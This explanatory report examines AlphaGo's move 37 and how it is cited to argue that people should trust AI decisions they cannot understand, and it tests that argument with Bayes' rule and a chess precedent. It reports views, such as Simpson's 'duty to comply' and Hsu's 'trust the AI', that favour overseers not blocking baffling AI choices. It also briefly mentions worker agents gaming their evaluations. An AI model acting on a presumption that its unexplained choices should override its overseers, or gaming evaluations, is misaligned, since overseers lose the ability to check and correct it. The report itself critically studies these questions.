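# Superhuman game moves as an argument for trusting AI decisions nobody understands

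## What move 37 was and how AlphaGo chose it

Move 37 is the name Go players and AI researchers give to a move that AlphaGo played in Seoul on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo, a computer program built by Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, was playing the second game of a five-game match against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. Expert commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and then the match.

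The move has since become a stock example in arguments about artificial intelligence in general. The argument is that a capable system did something that looked wrong to the experts, but the experts were mistaken, so the next time a capable system does something strange, there are probably good reasons for it that people cannot see. In this report, a choice is *baffling* if competent people who examine it can see no good reason for it. *The precedent* is the use of move 37, and of similar moves in other games, as evidence that baffling AI choices have good hidden reasons. How much the precedent can support depends on details of Go and AlphaGo that are easily left out when the story is retold.

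### The game and its received rules

Go is an ancient Chinese game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player who surrounds enemy stones captures them and removes them from the board. Players try to fence off empty territory, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White gets extra points to compensate. White got 7.5 points in the Seoul match, according to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Google's running log of the event.

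The rules of Go are short, but its scale makes it difficult. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, puts a typical game at around 150 moves with around 250 options at each, which makes a tree of roughly 10^360 positions. Nobody can search them all, so human players rely on principles handed down over centuries, many of them about how far from the edge to place a stone. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, quote a saying that there is influence on the fourth line, territory on the third and only defeat on the second. Influence means the effect stones have on the area around them.

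A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone to limit the territory it can make. The opponent usually pushes along underneath, nearer the edge, and collects safe points there while the attacker builds a wall facing the centre. On the third or fourth line this is a fair trade, because the strip along the edge is narrow. On the fifth line the opponent gets a wider strip, which was conventionally considered too much to give away. AlphaGo, playing Black, made its shoulder hit on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, at P10.

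### What happened in game 2

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, includes two accounts from people who had worked on AlphaGo. David Silver, one of its lead researchers, was in Seoul. He says the move so shocked Go players that they suspected a mistake by Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who sat across from Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones. Silver says players learn from childhood that a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line.

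Marc Lanctot watched from DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was narrating the games for the staff. Baker knew both Go and the technology inside AlphaGo. At move 37 he was visibly surprised, paused, and then tried aloud to work out why the program had played there. For the next hour or two, the staff were unsure how the game would go and traded theories about what the plan might be.

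These are fond memories from people with good reason to be proud of the result, and Silver gave his four years after the match. Lanctot's is more useful because it concerns the people best placed to explain the move. They had the source code and had helped write it, but they were guessing like everyone else.

Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying to move 37, according to Dean; ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’* gives the time as 15 minutes. Lee lost the game after nearly five hours and 211 moves, with both sides having used up their two hours of thinking time and gone into overtime. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports him saying afterwards that he was speechless and had never felt ahead. Go experts still disagree about whether move 37 caused his loss. AlphaGo won the match four games to one, and Lee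 won the fourth game after the program made an error.

### How AlphaGo selected a move

No program can search the whole tree of possible moves in Go, so AlphaGo limited its search in two ways. It looked at only a few promising moves in each position, and it stopped well before the end of the game and estimated who was winning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network for each task. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which are set by training on examples.

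The *policy network* takes in the board and gives every possible next move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million moves from human games to predict what the human had played. On its own, it was a fairly weak player. Dean reports that it won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older Go program that rarely beat top amateurs.

DeepMind then improved a copy of this network through self-play. The copy played earlier versions of itself, and after each game an update made the moves it had played more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. After more than a million games, it won 85% of its games against Pachi.

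The stronger player's main use was to produce data for the *value network*, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. No data exist for games against the best possible opponent, which would be the ideal measure, so the self-play version played another 30 million games against itself. The value network learned to predict each game's result from a single position in it. A good position for AlphaGo was therefore one from which a fairly strong program tended to beat a copy of itself.

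Tree search joined the two networks together. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, was about ten years old by then. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver* episode, Silver explains the original idea: to judge a position, let the computer play random moves from there to the end of the game, many times over, and count who wins. Programs built this way got as far as strong amateur level and stuck. AlphaGo kept the framework and put the trained networks inside it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a survey of the field, divides the search into four stages, which the program repeats over and over before each move:

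1. **Select.** Starting from the current board, the program walks down the tree, at each position taking the move with the highest value of Q + c·P/(1 + N). Q is the average result of earlier walks through that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of earlier walks, and c is a factor common to all the moves in that position.
2. **Expand.** When the walk reaches the edge of the tree, the program adds a new position and runs the policy network on it to get probabilities for the moves that could follow.
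3. **Evaluate.** The value network gives the new position an estimate, v. A much faster and cruder policy also plays the game out to the end, with result z. The program blends the two as (1 − λ)v + λz, where λ is a fixed weight.
4. **Back up.** The blended score goes into the average Q of every move on the path that led there.

When the time for the move runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the search has visited most.

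When AlphaGo chose move 37, the candidate moves for its search came from the network trained to imitate humans, even though the self-play version was the better player. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) reports that the imitation network worked better in this role, probably because humans spread their choices over a range of promising moves while the self-play network had narrowed to a single best one. AlphaGo's evaluation of where each candidate led came largely from self-play.

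The selection formula shows how the search could overrule the policy network. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.3 and another 0.0001. The bonus term for the likely move starts out 3,000 times larger, so the search tries that move first. But a move's bonus shrinks each time the search visits it, and after 2,999 visits to the likely move and none to the unlikely one, the two bonuses are equal. From then on, the choice depends on the moves' average scores. If the positions that follow the unlikely move keep scoring better, the search visits it more often and the program plays it.

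If AlphaGo followed its published design, something like this must have happened at move 37, because the policy network rated the move very unlikely and only the evaluations could have made it the top choice. DeepMind kept training the program until shortly before the match, so the version that played in Seoul may have differed in its details.

### What "1 in 10,000" measures

The best-known number about move 37 is 1 in 10,000, which Google announced after the match as the chance, on its data, of a human playing the move. It comes from the policy network, which imitates human players, and is an estimate of how often a strong human would play there in that position. It doesn't measure how good the move was, though people sometimes repeat it as if it did. A terrible move that no strong player would consider also gets a tiny probability.

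The same announcement gives the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's own move 78 in game 4, which set up his only win. Lee found that move during play, so the figure does not mean a move is beyond human reach either.

With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty, so a player choosing among them at random would have picked P10 about thirty times as often as the network predicted a strong player would. The network had learned from millions of examples that strong players avoid such points.

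Sources differ on how strong those people were. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes the training set as 160,000 grandmaster games, while Dean describes it as the moves of strong players on an online server. The documentary *AlphaGo*, transcribed in Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, describes it as games by strong amateurs. If the documentary is right, the figure is weak evidence of how likely a world-class professional was to find the move.

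### In what sense nobody understood it

Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but move 37 convinced him it was creative. One of DeepMind's engineers says in the documentary that it is "really a very, very simple program", and Dean, who teaches the method to students at Cornell, basically agrees. The engineer's description is compatible with Lee's. The procedure fits on a page, and the engineers could inspect every step of it.

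The AlphaGo team could also record what the program did and step through a game to see which continuation it expected. American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016) reports that DeepMind later published the program's real-time assessments of all five games. It is therefore possible to give a partial answer to why AlphaGo played P10, which is that its search explored that move most often because the positions that followed scored well.

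It is harder to explain why those positions scored well. The value network outputs only a single number. It computes that number through a long chain of multiplications and additions over the entire board, and nothing in that chain corresponds to a sentence such as "this stone makes the top and the right side work together". Reasons of that sort in the commentaries come from Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten the previous October, and the two top Chinese professionals who helped him write the commentaries.

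On the day of the game, the Go programmer Anders Kierulf was already arguing in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016) that move 37, a shoulder hit, made sense of two odd earlier moves, 15 and 29, and that AlphaGo had ended up with about ten points of territory in the area. That is a good reason in Go terms, but the game record cannot show whether it had anything to do with how the value network produced its number.

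Human experts can't always explain their choices either. The documentary notes that a great player, asked about a move, will sometimes say only that it felt right. But move 37 baffled people for only a few hours. By the evening they had begun to find reasons for it, and according to Silver, the idea is now an accepted part of Go knowledge.

### Objective, verification and overseer

A system's *objective* is what its choices are actually selected to achieve. AlphaGo's objective was winning. It is unusually easy to be sure of this because the only reward in self-play was the result of the game, the value network learned to predict that result, and the search favored moves that led to a win. Only the imitator had a different target, matching human moves, and it just supplied suggestions. Winning by half a point counted as much as winning by fifty, so a move that seems to give points away can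 still serve the objective.

*Verification* means testing whether a choice was good without relying on the system's own assessment. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, said after game 2 that AlphaGo had been confident of victory from about the midpoint, when the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. That confidence was AlphaGo's own assessment, but the result came a few hours later under rules both sides had accepted in advance, and anyone could read it without trusting AlphaGo. The result tested all of AlphaGo's moves together, and a single move is harder to grade.

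The match had no *overseer*, meaning a person or body that can approve, block or reverse a system's choice. Huang's job was to put the stone where the program indicated, whatever he thought of the move. If DeepMind had seated a top professional beside him with the power to veto apparent blunders, the reactions on the day suggest that the professional would very likely have vetoed move 37, and that the commentators would have called the veto sensible.

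## What people cite the move to prove

A professional with a veto would probably have stopped a move that Go players now accept. Writers on business, war and science have drawn lessons from this, some much stronger than others.

The weakest claim, the *possibility claim*, is that a baffling choice can be good. The stronger *presumption of hidden reasons* is that people should assume by default that a capable system's baffling choice is good. The *policy claim*, which is stronger still, is that people should not block a choice just because they can't follow it.

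One good example is enough to prove the possibility claim, that an AI decision nobody understands can be right. It is far from enough to support the presumption that such decisions are likely to be right, or the policy of acting on them, because one success doesn't show how often they fail.

### Baffling choices that turned out well

DeepMind itself draws a fairly modest conclusion from the move. In *From games to biology and beyond*, a post for the tenth anniversary, Hassabis (2026) took it as a signal that AI techniques were ready for real scientific problems. This claim is about what the methods could do and doesn't require anyone to accept a strange result on trust.

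The Wall Street Journal also marked the anniversary, on 7 August 2026. According to a summary by El Balad, an Arabic-language news site, the newspaper described the move as a first flash of AI's future and said that what was then an extraordinary breakthrough is now familiar, with AI producing unexpected solutions in medicine, engineering and programming. This is a little stronger than claiming that AI can find such solutions, because it is a claim about how often AI does so. But it doesn't account for AI's unexpected failures.

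"Move 37" has also become a common noun. A forum post titled *what was so great about move 37* uses it as shorthand for AI coming up with "creative, highly effective ideas that no human would ever consider". The writer admits to never having played Go and to knowing the move's importance only at second hand, although it has influenced their views about AI a lot. This definition includes success, so a choice that baffles everyone and then fails doesn't count as a move 37. Anyone who applies the term to a strange new decision before the results are in is therefore assuming that the decision will succeed, which is what they needed to find out.

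In 2019 former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and MIT dean Daniel Huttenlocher wrote about a similar case in The Atlantic. Their essay, *The Metamorphosis*, discusses AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, without using human games. Some of its moves looked odd or wrong to people and to older chess programs, but it beat them all. The three expect "comparable discoveries by AI in other fields" and think people will struggle to understand nearly all of them.

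A discovery, though, has already proved right. The prediction that AI's discoveries will be hard to understand doesn't imply that its hard-to-understand outputs will be discoveries, but a quick reader can easily confuse the two claims. Kissinger and his co-authors' own example from outside games is not very flattering to AI. Some driverless cars occasionally join human drivers in inching forward at a red light, though nothing in the rules given to the cars suggests that they should. Kissinger and his co-authors ask what the cars have learned and for what purpose, but leave the question open.

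### Strange decisions in business

In the Fortune article *Learning to love the bot*, Kahn (2019) cites move 37 to argue against management scholars who were telling corporate boards not to abandon common sense and human intuition. He points out that anyone who strictly followed that advice would never play move 37, and that managers who don't learn to trust their algorithms could be missing "golden insights".

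This is a good argument against a rule that common sense should always prevail. It does not establish the opposite rule, and Kahn doesn't claim it does. He immediately asks, "how will a board tell the difference between move 37 and a 737 crash?" He means the two fatal Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which an automated system acted on faulty sensor data and the pilots had no easy way to tell. Fortune's headline for the piece was about managers needing to understand AI's logic before they use it, so it would be unfair to count Kahn as a supporter of the policy claim.

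He had few real cases to work with in 2019. The closest was Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm that gave an algorithm a seat on its board in 2014. The firm used the algorithm mostly to veto investments people had proposed, the reverse of a person vetoing an AI's choice, and had since stopped using it.

By late 2026, the idea of AI helping to run a company was much less exotic. In *Move 37 in the Boardroom*, the pseudonymous investment writer Liberty (2026) asks what happens when outsiders can no longer understand corporate strategy. Liberty begins with the leading AI labs, which already use their unreleased models to write code and design chips. The labs could use the same models to run their businesses, with thousands of agents working on a single decision, and would mainly need computing power they already have.

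That would be awkward for investors, because much of their work is modeling executives and they have no feel for how an AI model thinks. They read the letters, listen to the earnings calls and form a picture of how a chief executive thinks. Liberty suggests this works because investors' brains are not very different from chief executives', which gives them a decent feel for human ambition and blind spots.

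Liberty's example is a company that will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and power over a decade. Spotting the next shortage six months or a year before its competitors would be worth a great deal to the company. If it then bought early, it would seem to be wildly overpaying until everyone else noticed the shortage.

The example is useful because it has an ordinary explanation. The buyer has worked out something about future supply that others haven't, so the purchase is right even though it baffles them. But a company that really was wildly overpaying would look the same from the outside.

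Liberty asks whether AI could make "very good decisions that appear totally puzzling", and a few lines later treats strategic moves that outsiders can't follow as the corporate equivalent of move 37. That comparison fits only the moves that turn out well. But Liberty immediately adds that a Go game has a closed board and a result within hours, whereas a giant acquisition may take years to judge and nobody ever sees how the alternative would have gone. Liberty also asks how an outsider could tell whether anyone was playing multidimensional chess at all.

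The essay also describes a management decision by an AI that few people would compare to move 37. In an experiment by Ethan Mollick, a business professor, a lead AI responded to worker agents gaming their evaluations by writing a compliance manual, which reached 87,500 words in twelve days. Liberty suggests that bureaucracy may come with coordinating many intelligent actors, human or not. Anyone who presumed that the AI had hidden reasons would have to assume that the manual needed to be that long.

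### From "can be good" to "is probably good"

The physicist Steve Hsu (2017) goes further in *AI knows best*, writing that humans will have to learn to "trust the AI" without understanding why it is right. He wrote this in May, when a newer version of AlphaGo was playing Ke Jie, then the world's top player, so he is discussing AlphaGo in general rather than move 37. He says he often makes a similar point to his children, telling them that if they disagree with him at their age, "chances are that Dad is right".

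That is very close to the presumption of hidden reasons. By default, the generally more competent party is assumed to be right in a disagreement, even if nobody else follows its reasoning in the particular case. This is a sensible default for most children, but it relies on a father who has usually been right in such disagreements and who wants what is good for them. Hsu adds that he always tries to explain his thinking, which gives the children some chance to notice when he is wrong, but he doubts that people could follow even a detailed explanation of AlphaGo's strategy.

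With the phrase "why it is right", Hsu assumes that it is right. That was justified in Go, since Ke himself said the program had become like a god of the game. Hsu then extends the point to neuroscience, genomics and molecular dynamics, where machine predictions were already outdoing other methods in some areas. He extends it only to fields where scientists can compare a prediction with what happens, and does not mention companies, armies or governments.

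The fullest version of the argument is about war. *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, by the philosopher Thomas Simpson, considers AI systems that recommend plans to commanders. Simpson coins the term "unpredictable brilliance" for what AlphaGo showed at move 37, which proved decisive although even expert observers did not foresee this when it was played.

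Simpson adds more cases, mostly from the defense analyst Paul Scharre. The poker program Libratus routinely beat people with betting tactics that players generally consider poor. AlphaZero would sacrifice its queen for a positional advantage that proved useful much later. An AI pilot that strongly favored flying straight at its opponent and shooting beat a human 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Simpson infers from these cases that AI advisers in military headquarters are likely to be unpredictably brilliant too. He expects some of their plans to look wasteful or dangerous, and thinks those plans will probably offer the greatest advantage.

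Here the possibility claim becomes something like the presumption. All of these cases are successes in games or simulations with a score. Human pilots already knew about the dogfight tactic, so it wasn't baffling. They avoided it because it is extremely dangerous and very hard to carry out, and Simpson himself says it is a further question how well the simulation predicts real combat. Observers could reach the verdict of "brilliance" only after the game. A commander looking at a strange plan can see that it is unpredictable, but she has to guess whether it is brilliant.

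Simpson admits that nobody can know in advance whether the AI's plan carries less risk than the plans a human would choose. He adds in a footnote that nobody can know afterwards either, because the other plan was never tried.

### Whether people should get out of the way

Simpson also bases a policy on the argument. Suppose the AI recommends sending a main battle tank into a town where a commander would normally send infantry on foot. The plan looks like a blunder, because tanks are vulnerable to infantry in built-up areas, but Simpson imagines a good reason for it. The AI may have intelligence indicating that enemy infantry are very unlikely to be in the immediate area, and a fast, powerful tank could drive the enemy out of unfinished positions that would block a crucial bridge. The commander may not know any of this. But the plan could also be a blunder. Simpson mentions that Russia broke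 the usual rule about tanks in the first year of its invasion of Ukraine, and that this explains a significant share of its casualties.

By assumption, the plan goes against the accepted principles of her profession, so she can't use them to judge it on its merits. Simpson concludes that she has only the system's general reliability to go on, and assessing that is mainly the job of the people who tested and approved the system. Once she has confirmed that the system suits the situation, she can do little but accept the recommendation. She gets neither blame if the plan fails nor praise if it succeeds, and Simpson expects this to lead to a "post-heroic era of warfare".

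Simpson ends by saying that commanders have "a duty to comply" with the AI's plan, but only insofar as it will help the commander achieve her objective with less risk to her own side and to civilians, and only if her military knows this. He has already said that nobody can know this about a particular plan, so the knowledge has to come from testing the system as a whole. He therefore moves the human check from the single decision to the approval of the system, which is a good deal more careful than telling officers to trust the machine.

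Claims can become stronger when other people repeat them. *The Age of AI* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2021) says that once AI outperforms humans at a task, failing to apply it, "at least as an adjunct to human efforts", may increasingly appear perverse or even negligent. A critical review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, quotes the sentence without that phrase. The omission brings the sentence much closer to the policy claim, because the full version is compatible with a human consulting the AI and then overruling it.

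The reviewer is also concerned by the book's early suggestion that commanders might defer to an AI that would sacrifice some citizens to save a larger number, but says the book later proposes a more reasoned approach to strategic defense. The reviewer contrasts the book with an essay Kissinger wrote alone in 2018, in which he expected AI to make bigger mistakes than humans do, and to make them faster.

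Doctors already face a version of the commander's problem. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) discusses the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system bases its advice on the outcomes of thousands of patients and updates that advice every four hours. It can go against usual practice by recommending sudden changes in the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

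A sudden change in the recommended treatment might reflect an insight that doctors lack, since clinicians do sometimes leave a treatment unchanged for too long. But it could also occur because the system's mathematical model ignores the patient's earlier states, so nothing in it favors continuity. According to the paper, it also isn't clear that clinicians' reluctance to change a treatment is always harmful. The doctor still makes the final decision.

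Doctors who can overrule an AI tend to use that power. *Nothing works without the doctor* (2022) found that physicians who had tried out a diagnostic aid often went back to their own assessment when they could no longer follow the system's rationale. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of choice in a simulated ward in London. Each of 38 intensive care doctors saw six patients, played by a mannequin, and received dosing advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the advice and made a third of it unsafe. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

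This result partly supports the human veto. One of the unsafe recommendations was to sharply raise vasopressors in a patient whose blood pressure was already high. But the researchers defined "unsafe" as an extremely high or low dose, while noting that the best doses for an individual patient remain unknown. If an extreme dose had been right, the experiment would still have counted it as unsafe and the doctor who stopped it as correct. So the study can show that doctors catch alarming advice, but not how often they would reject advice that, like move 37, looks wrong but is right.

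Even a justified presumption would not settle what people should do. Simpson points out that a patient is entitled to choose a treatment she understands over one with better odds, whereas a soldier on operations has to follow orders. Kahn quotes Robert Seamans, a business professor at New York University, who makes the more practical point that a company has to win over employees and investors to carry out a strategy, and can't do that without explaining the rationale. AlphaGo didn't face this difficulty because it only needed Aja Huang to place its stones on the board.

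### The same move as a warning

Some people tell the story of move 37 to make nearly the opposite point. Kartik Hosanagar does so in *A Human's Guide to Machine Intelligence*, excerpted in Founding Fuel. He describes the move with obvious enjoyment, then asks why it might be disturbing. His main worry is that AlphaGo's own developers couldn't understand it.

Hosanagar thinks designers face a trade-off. An algorithm that follows explicit rules is predictable but fails on problems nobody prepared it for. One that learns from messy real-world data handles those problems better, but its behavior surprises people more. He writes that surprises from a Go program trouble nobody outside Go, but that understanding and predicting algorithms becomes more urgent when they make life-altering decisions. He doesn't reject opaque systems outright, and he points out that people can't always say why a pilot,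 a manager or a doctor did something either.

*Policy Roundtable: Artificial Intelligence and International Security* quotes Scharre, who supplied many of Simpson's examples, as warning that AI systems with superhuman performance in some settings can "fail catastrophically in others". It also cites his point, made with Michael Horowitz, that DeepMind had to train a separate version of AlphaZero for each game. That point is now dated because today's models are far more general, but the warning about uneven performance has held up better.

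In March 2026 a columnist at the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun asked Gemini, Google's AI model, about AlphaGo's move 37 and Lee's move 78. Gemini replied that AI presents the right answer but can't explain the reason, and that humans learn new strategies by looking at the answer. The columnist wondered whether this was a sly answer meant to reassure people, and found it chilling. People usually tell the story this way, so there is no need to suspect Gemini of slyness, but its summary leaves out the possibility that the AI's answer is wrong.

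### The argument in its strongest form

None of these people sets out the whole argument for deferring to a baffling choice, though Simpson comes close. It is worth putting together from its best parts:

1. In 2016 a system that played better than the experts made a choice for which they could see no good reason, and the choice was good.
2. So a choice can be good even if competent people can see no good reason for it.
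3. If a system is clearly better than its overseers at a task, then it is right more often than not when it disagrees with them, including when they can't see why.
4. This system is clearly better than its overseers at this task, and its record includes choices of this kind.
5. This system's choices are selected to achieve what its overseers want.
6. So this system's baffling choice is probably good.
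7. If overseers block every choice that baffles them, the good choices they lose will cost more than the bad ones they stop.
8. So overseers should not block a choice merely because they can't follow it.

The possibility claim is step 2, the presumption is step 6 and the policy is step 8.

This is a serious argument. Under it, overseers would treat the system roughly as a sensible patient treats a good surgeon. It doesn't depend on the system being infallible or on its reasons staying beyond human understanding forever. The veto also has a real drawback, because an overseer who blocks everything she can't follow limits the system to her own level of understanding in exactly the cases where its greater ability would have been most useful.

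### Which premises the match supports

The match is good evidence for premise 1. The move only has to have been sound for the argument to work, and strong players came to accept it, whether or not it decided the game. The possibility claim follows, but it was hardly in doubt, since anyone who has played a much stronger opponent has met good moves they couldn't follow. The match in Seoul showed that this could also happen to the best players in the world.

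The match only partly supports premise 3, that a stronger system is usually right when it disagrees with people. AlphaGo won four games out of five, which is good evidence that it was the stronger player over whole games. But nobody kept a separate score for the moves that experts disputed, and AlphaGo made an error in the game it lost.

Premise 4 requires the system to be better at the task, with a record that covers similar choices. AlphaGo met this requirement in Go, but companies have a harder time meeting it. Brian Uzzi, a management professor whom Kahn interviewed, said that firms make too few big strategic decisions to train an algorithm on them. Modern models don't depend on that sort of training data, but a firm would still have too few decisions to test one on. Liberty adds that new models replace old ones every few months, so any existing record may be for an earlier model.

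This problem is worse in war. A commander can train with a system for months and learn a lot about when to trust it. But as Simpson says, no exercise includes the actual enemy, and the enemy changes its methods in response to what it meets. The most important advice will often concern a situation the tests did not cover.

In Seoul there was also no doubt about premise 5, that the system's choices served what people wanted from it. But Simpson shows why that premise could fail elsewhere. AlphaGo's designers built it to maximize its chance of winning, whatever the margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a large one. This made little difference in a board game, but a commander may care very much how narrowly she wins, and an adviser built the same way would give that no weight.

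The match doesn't support premise 7, which is about the downsides of blocking and not blocking. Nobody in Seoul had to decide whether to let the move through. At worst, DeepMind would lose a game of Go and miss out on a million-dollar prize, which it gave to charity. In Simpson's headquarters, a strange plan nearly always moves risk from some soldiers to others, and those put at greater risk may never find out.

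## What a baffling choice shows about its own quality

Step 6 of that argument is the presumption that a capable system's baffling choice is probably good. When a choice baffles an overseer, the probability that it is good depends on how often the system chooses well in general and on how much more likely its bad choices are to baffle people than its good ones.

### Bayes' rule and two invented systems

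Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, shows how to combine these two facts. Call a choice *sound* if it is a good way of getting what people wanted from the system, and *unsound* otherwise. Then:

*odds that a baffling choice is sound = odds that any choice is sound × (share of sound choices that baffle ÷ share of unsound choices that baffle)*

In an example with invented numbers, a program that plays Go makes 1,000 moves, of which 990 are sound and 10 are errors. Experts review every move and find 2% of the sound moves and 50% of the errors baffling. That makes about 20 baffling sound moves and 5 baffling errors, so about 80% of the baffling moves are sound.

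So far the presumption holds, since an expert who vetoed every baffling move would be wrong four times out of five. But the experts' failure to see a reason for a move was still evidence against it, lowering the chance that it was sound from 99% to 80%. The 25 baffling moves also contain half of the engine's errors, so anyone with time to double-check only 25 moves should check those.

Another invented example is an AI that advises a company. Of its 1,000 choices, 900 are sound, 50 are errors and 50 serve some objective other than the company's. If experts are baffled by 2% of the sound choices, as before, and by 50% of the rest, only about 26% of the baffling choices are sound.

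| | Go engine | Business adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Sound choices | 990 | 900 |
| Errors | 10 | 50 |
| Choices serving another objective | 0 | 50 |
| Baffling sound choices | 19.8 | 18 |
| Baffling unsound choices | 5 | 50 |
| Chance that any choice is sound | 99% | 90% |
| Chance that a baffling choice is sound | 80% | 26% |

The two columns differ only in the system's general reliability, so that alone decides whether the presumption is right. The presumption has to come from prior knowledge of the system, because the strangeness of the choice lowers the odds of soundness by a factor of 25 in both cases.

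With that factor, a system has to be sound more than about 96% of the time before its baffling choices are more likely to be good than bad. This causes trouble for step 3 of the argument, which says that a system clearly better than its overseers is right more often than not when it disagrees with them. Suppose a manager left to herself decides soundly 80% of the time and her AI adviser does so 95% of the time. The adviser is clearly better, but only about 43% of its baffling choices are sound. The manager would make more mistakes than the adviser if she did the whole job, but she can still recognize many of its mistakes when she sees them. (Blocking them only helps, of course, if she has something better to do instead.)

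The factor of 25 is also invented, and in practice it would depend on who examines the moves and for how long. If the engine gets much stronger, more of its sound moves will baffle the experts. Suppose 20% of them do, instead of 2%. Then about 98% of its baffling moves are sound, mainly because the experts have become worse at judging its moves.

A move that still baffles experts after longer study is more likely to be an error. Suppose about 20 of the engine's 25 baffling moves are sound and 5 are errors, and that with more study the experts find the reason for three-quarters of the sound moves but for none of the errors. About five of each remain, so a move that still baffles them is as likely to be an error as not. Move 37 baffled people for only a few hours, so it is a weaker precedent for choices that still look wrong after proper study than for choices that look wrong at first.

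### When failing to see a reason is evidence

Philosophers of religion have argued about this kind of inference for decades. In 1979 William Rowe described a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and takes days to die. Nobody can think of a good reason for an all-powerful and loving God to allow this, and Rowe argued that there probably isn't one. Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that people who see no reason for something are entitled to say there appears to be none only if it is reasonable for them to think they would probably see a reason if it existed.

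The condition is easy to accept in ordinary life. Someone who looks into a kitchen from the doorway and sees no horse can conclude there isn't one, but she can't conclude much from seeing no ants. Wykstra thought God's reasons would be more like the ants, since a mind so far beyond ours could easily have purposes we would miss.

A beginner who can't see the point of a grandmaster's move has no good reason to call it pointless, because he would miss the point of most of her good moves too. Suppose that 99% of her moves are sound, and that he is baffled by 90% of her sound moves and 95% of her errors. By Bayes' rule, 98.9% of the moves that baffle him are sound, so his bafflement is almost worthless as evidence of a move's quality.

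But his bafflement is worthless as evidence either way. The 98.9% is just the 99% he started with because he knew she was a grandmaster. If he watched the business adviser instead, his bafflement would also leave its 90% almost unchanged, and he would keep trusting it through errors that an expert would have caught. If he knew nothing about the player, Wykstra's condition would not give him a number to start from. The condition blocks the step from "I see no reason" to "there is no reason", but it does not establish that there is a good reason.

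The comparison with a chess master therefore assumes a lot, because the beginner already knows that the grandmaster plays well and is trying to win. Rowe and Wykstra, by contrast, disagreed about whether a good and wise mind is behind events. People may likewise be unsure how good a new AI system is and what its choices are meant to achieve. Critics of Wykstra's approach have added that if good reasons can be so well hidden, there could also be hidden reasons for deceiving people.

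Unlike beginners, the commentators in Seoul could see the point of most good Go moves, so by Wykstra's condition their failure to see the point of move 37 was evidence of a mistake. They reasonably suspected an error, but the move was sound. In the invented example, too, most of the moves that experts reasonably suspect are sound.

Wykstra's condition is also cruder than Bayes' rule, because it either permits the claim or forbids it. Under Bayes' rule, bafflement is evidence whenever sound and unsound choices baffle people at different rates, even if the difference is small. An overseer who would miss half of a system's good reasons should still become a little more suspicious when she sees none, provided the system's mistakes would baffle her more often than its sound choices would.

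### How Deep Blue's engineers came to trust strange moves

The best real case for the presumption comes from chess. Murray Campbell helped design Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), he said the machine repeatedly played moves that upset the team. They assumed there was a bug, investigated at length and found that every other move would have lost or made the position much worse. This happened more often as the programs got stronger, until a strange move was "almost always a good move rather than a bug".

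According to Campbell, human players have something like censors in their heads that rule out most moves at a glance as senseless. These censors are nearly always right, but they occasionally reject a good move. A program that searches by brute force doesn't have this blind spot, so it finds odd sequences that people call beautiful in hindsight. This is a reason to expect any system that searches widely in a game with clear rules to find sound moves that baffle experts.

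Campbell was drawing on more than one famous move. The engineers had treated strange moves as possible bugs and checked them one at a time, which gave them a direct estimate of the probability that Bayes' rule is supposed to produce. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who helped them prepare, played the machine daily and sent them notes on suspicious moves, including moves it had analyzed but not played. Sometimes the error was in the search or in how the machine scored positions. In other cases, Benjamin was mistaken.

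Campbell also attached a condition, that the programs had been debugged. In May 1997 Deep Blue had not been debugged quite enough.

### Deep Blue's random move

Kasparov won game 1 of the match, on 3 May. Near the end, Deep Blue was clearly losing and had been calculating a move that would make the game last as long as possible. In the radio story *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), Campbell says the machine switched at the last second to a completely different move, so bad that the team resigned right away. He says the move was random and caused by a bug.

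Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, gives the same explanation in his book *Behind Deep Blue*. *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a forum discussion that includes Hyatt, quotes the passages. The intended 44th move was rook to f5, but the machine moved the rook to d1. The same bug had already made a smaller version of Deep Blue give away a pawn in a training game, and Hsu connects it with the program's time management. A colleague worked late after game 1 and fixed it.

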